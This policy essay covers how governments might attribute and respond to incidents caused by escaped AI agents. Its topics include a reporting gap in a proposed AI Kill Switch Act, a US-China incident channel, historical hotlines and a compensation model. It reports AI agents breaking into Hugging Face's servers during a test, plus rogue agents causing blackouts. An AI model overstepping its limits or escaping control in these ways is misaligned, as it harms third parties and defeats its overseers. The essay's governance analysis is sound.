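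The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the Act would require developers to report only a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and loss of control, and only if they occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so a developer could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report, even though its models had entered another company's servers. It would make more sense to exempt only harm that stays inside the test.

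### A line between Washington and Beijing

The most direct remedy is a way for the accuser and the accused to talk, which the United States and China have begun to set up. In May 2026 they were discussing how to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Six days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

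The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Neither explains how the channel would work. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that in early October Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose. Bessent also said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents.

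By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Wang Zhiyuan (2026), writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, links the missing threshold to a dispute in which China insists on reciprocity and does not want Washington alone to decide what is a serious threat to national security.

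Bessent described alerts from each government about its own models. A government can send one only if it knows that one of its models is responsible. In the blockade case the software company has noticed nothing, so there would be no alert to send. The channel would be more useful if it also let each government ask questions, such as whether the other side recognised a list of traces.

It is also unclear who would answer. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue was part of regular trade talks. Trade officials meet often, which helps, but they don't run hacking units or power grids. The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An official facing a blackout would need to know in advance which channel to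 use.

American and Chinese security experts who meet unofficially are concerned that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). They propose a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, putting nuclear systems off limits, and keeping humans in control of consequential cyberattacks (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). The last two are probably more important when there are only minutes to respond, since officials may not even find the right person to call.

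Wang recounts a near miss first reported by CNN. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and realised that it was baseless. No hotline would have caught the mistake, since the Americans had made it themselves and did not know there was anything to ask about. Wang suspects that the story helped produce the agreement, because CNN published it two days before the New York talks, but neither government has connected the two.

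Older hotlines have a mixed record. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to answer his calls. Russia's top general was also hard to reach after a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

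Washington used its cyber link with Moscow in October 2016 to warn against interference in the presidential election. General Mark Milley twice called his Chinese counterpart in the last months of Trump's first term to calm fears of an American attack, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021). Chinese leaders may refuse calls to show anger but take them when they are afraid. If so, China might well answer a call after being wrongly accused, at least before anybody had punished it.

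### The same blackout with two different developers

How much these measures would help depends heavily on where the agent came from.

| Measure | Developer at home and willing to help | Developer in the rival state, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Independent body | Could check the developer's account and publish it, but slowly | Would have the victim's evidence but probably no logs |
| Allied statement | Makes an admission more believable | Rests on the same incomplete evidence |
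| Joint inquiry with the rival | Lets the rival see that it has been cleared | Could settle the case if the rival opens its logs, or stall it |
| Log search | Could find the agent within hours | Learns little if the rival's companies stay out |
| Signed identifier | Leads straight to the developer if the agent still signs | May name a developer who refuses to answer |
| Collection of known models | Tells investigators whom to ask first | May name the model but not who ran it |
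| Reporting law | Helps once the developer has noticed | Gives the victim no practical way to force a report |
| Channel between rivals | Lets the accuser withdraw its suspicion privately | Lets the rival admit an escape, if it knows of one and wants to |

Almost every measure works if a domestic developer is willing to cooperate, but most are then less necessary, because the company and its government can largely resolve the case between them. The rival would have strong reason to accept the developer's admission, because it would come from the accuser's own side. The case in the right-hand column is harder, because most measures there need help from the suspected state. Two exceptions are the collection of known models and a search for the same intruder in neutral countries, which could find victims that the rival had no reason to attack.

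### Secrets, vetoes and time

An intelligence agency may know from a source close to the rival's leader that the rival is innocent, but it can't reveal that source to a panel that includes Huawei. Davis and colleagues accept that their Consortium would sometimes have to say that only government intelligence could settle a case. For a rogue AI, the best evidence is more likely to be in a company's logs than in a spy's report. Companies have secrets too, but a court order or a contract can make a domestic company share them.

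An accused state or its allies can also block an inquiry. Russia used its Security Council veto to stop the MH17 tribunal and to end the joint UN-OPCW investigation in Syria. OPCW members, none of which has a veto there, got around this in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the inspectorate name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. But the OPCW already had a treaty, laboratories and two decades of experience, and no such organisation exists for AI.

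A state can exploit an inquiry by joining it. In April 2018, after Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent, Russia proposed a joint investigation. Britain called the idea perverse, and the OPCW's executive council voted it down. A suspect state that joins an investigation learns what the investigators know, and in an investigation of a blackout it would also learn how the victim defends its power grid. But an innocent rival might make the same offer, and would take a refusal as a sign that the accuser had already made up its mind.

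Governments have often acted long before investigators finished. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun chemical attack. It bombed Syria again, with Britain and France, a week after the Douma attack, as OPCW inspectors were arriving. Inquiries later supported both accusations, but their findings came more than six months after the first strikes and more than four years after the second. Had they cleared Syria, it would have been too late to prevent either response.

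An inquiry can save time by answering a narrower question than who was responsible. After the Skripal poisoning, the OPCW took 39 days to confirm which nerve agent had been used, and did not try to identify the attacker. During the blockade, technicians from both sides could compare samples from their power stations in a day or two and report only whether they had found the same software. An inquiry can also help before it reports anything by giving both governments a reason to wait, as one did after the Dogger Bank incident.

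### When a state claims it lost control

A guilty state could still excuse itself by claiming that an AI agent had escaped, and American policy already includes a default that would help it. Just Security describes a presidential memorandum under which officials treat a foreign hacking group as ordinary criminals unless intelligence agencies produce clear evidence of a link to a government. A similar rule for AI agents would protect innocent states from accusations based on weak evidence, but it would also protect a guilty state that left no evidence of its orders.

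A state would gain less from claiming that an AI agent had attacked without orders if it had to pay for the damage and help stop the agent either way. Russia paid compensation after its fleet mistakenly fired on British trawlers at Dogger Bank in 1904, without admitting that it had meant any harm. But high payments would discourage honest states from coming forward.

Suppose a state whose AI agent has escaped has a 30% chance of being found out if it keeps quiet, and would then face a penalty of 100. Its expected penalty for keeping quiet is 30, so it will admit the escape only if the compensation it must pay is below 30. But at that level, a state that gains 50 from blacking out its rival would profit from ordering the attack, claiming it was an accident and paying the compensation. If better tracing raised the chance of being found out to 60%, the expected penalty for keeping quiet would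 rise to 60. Compensation of 55 would then be low enough for the honest state to admit the escape and high enough to make the deliberate attack a loss.
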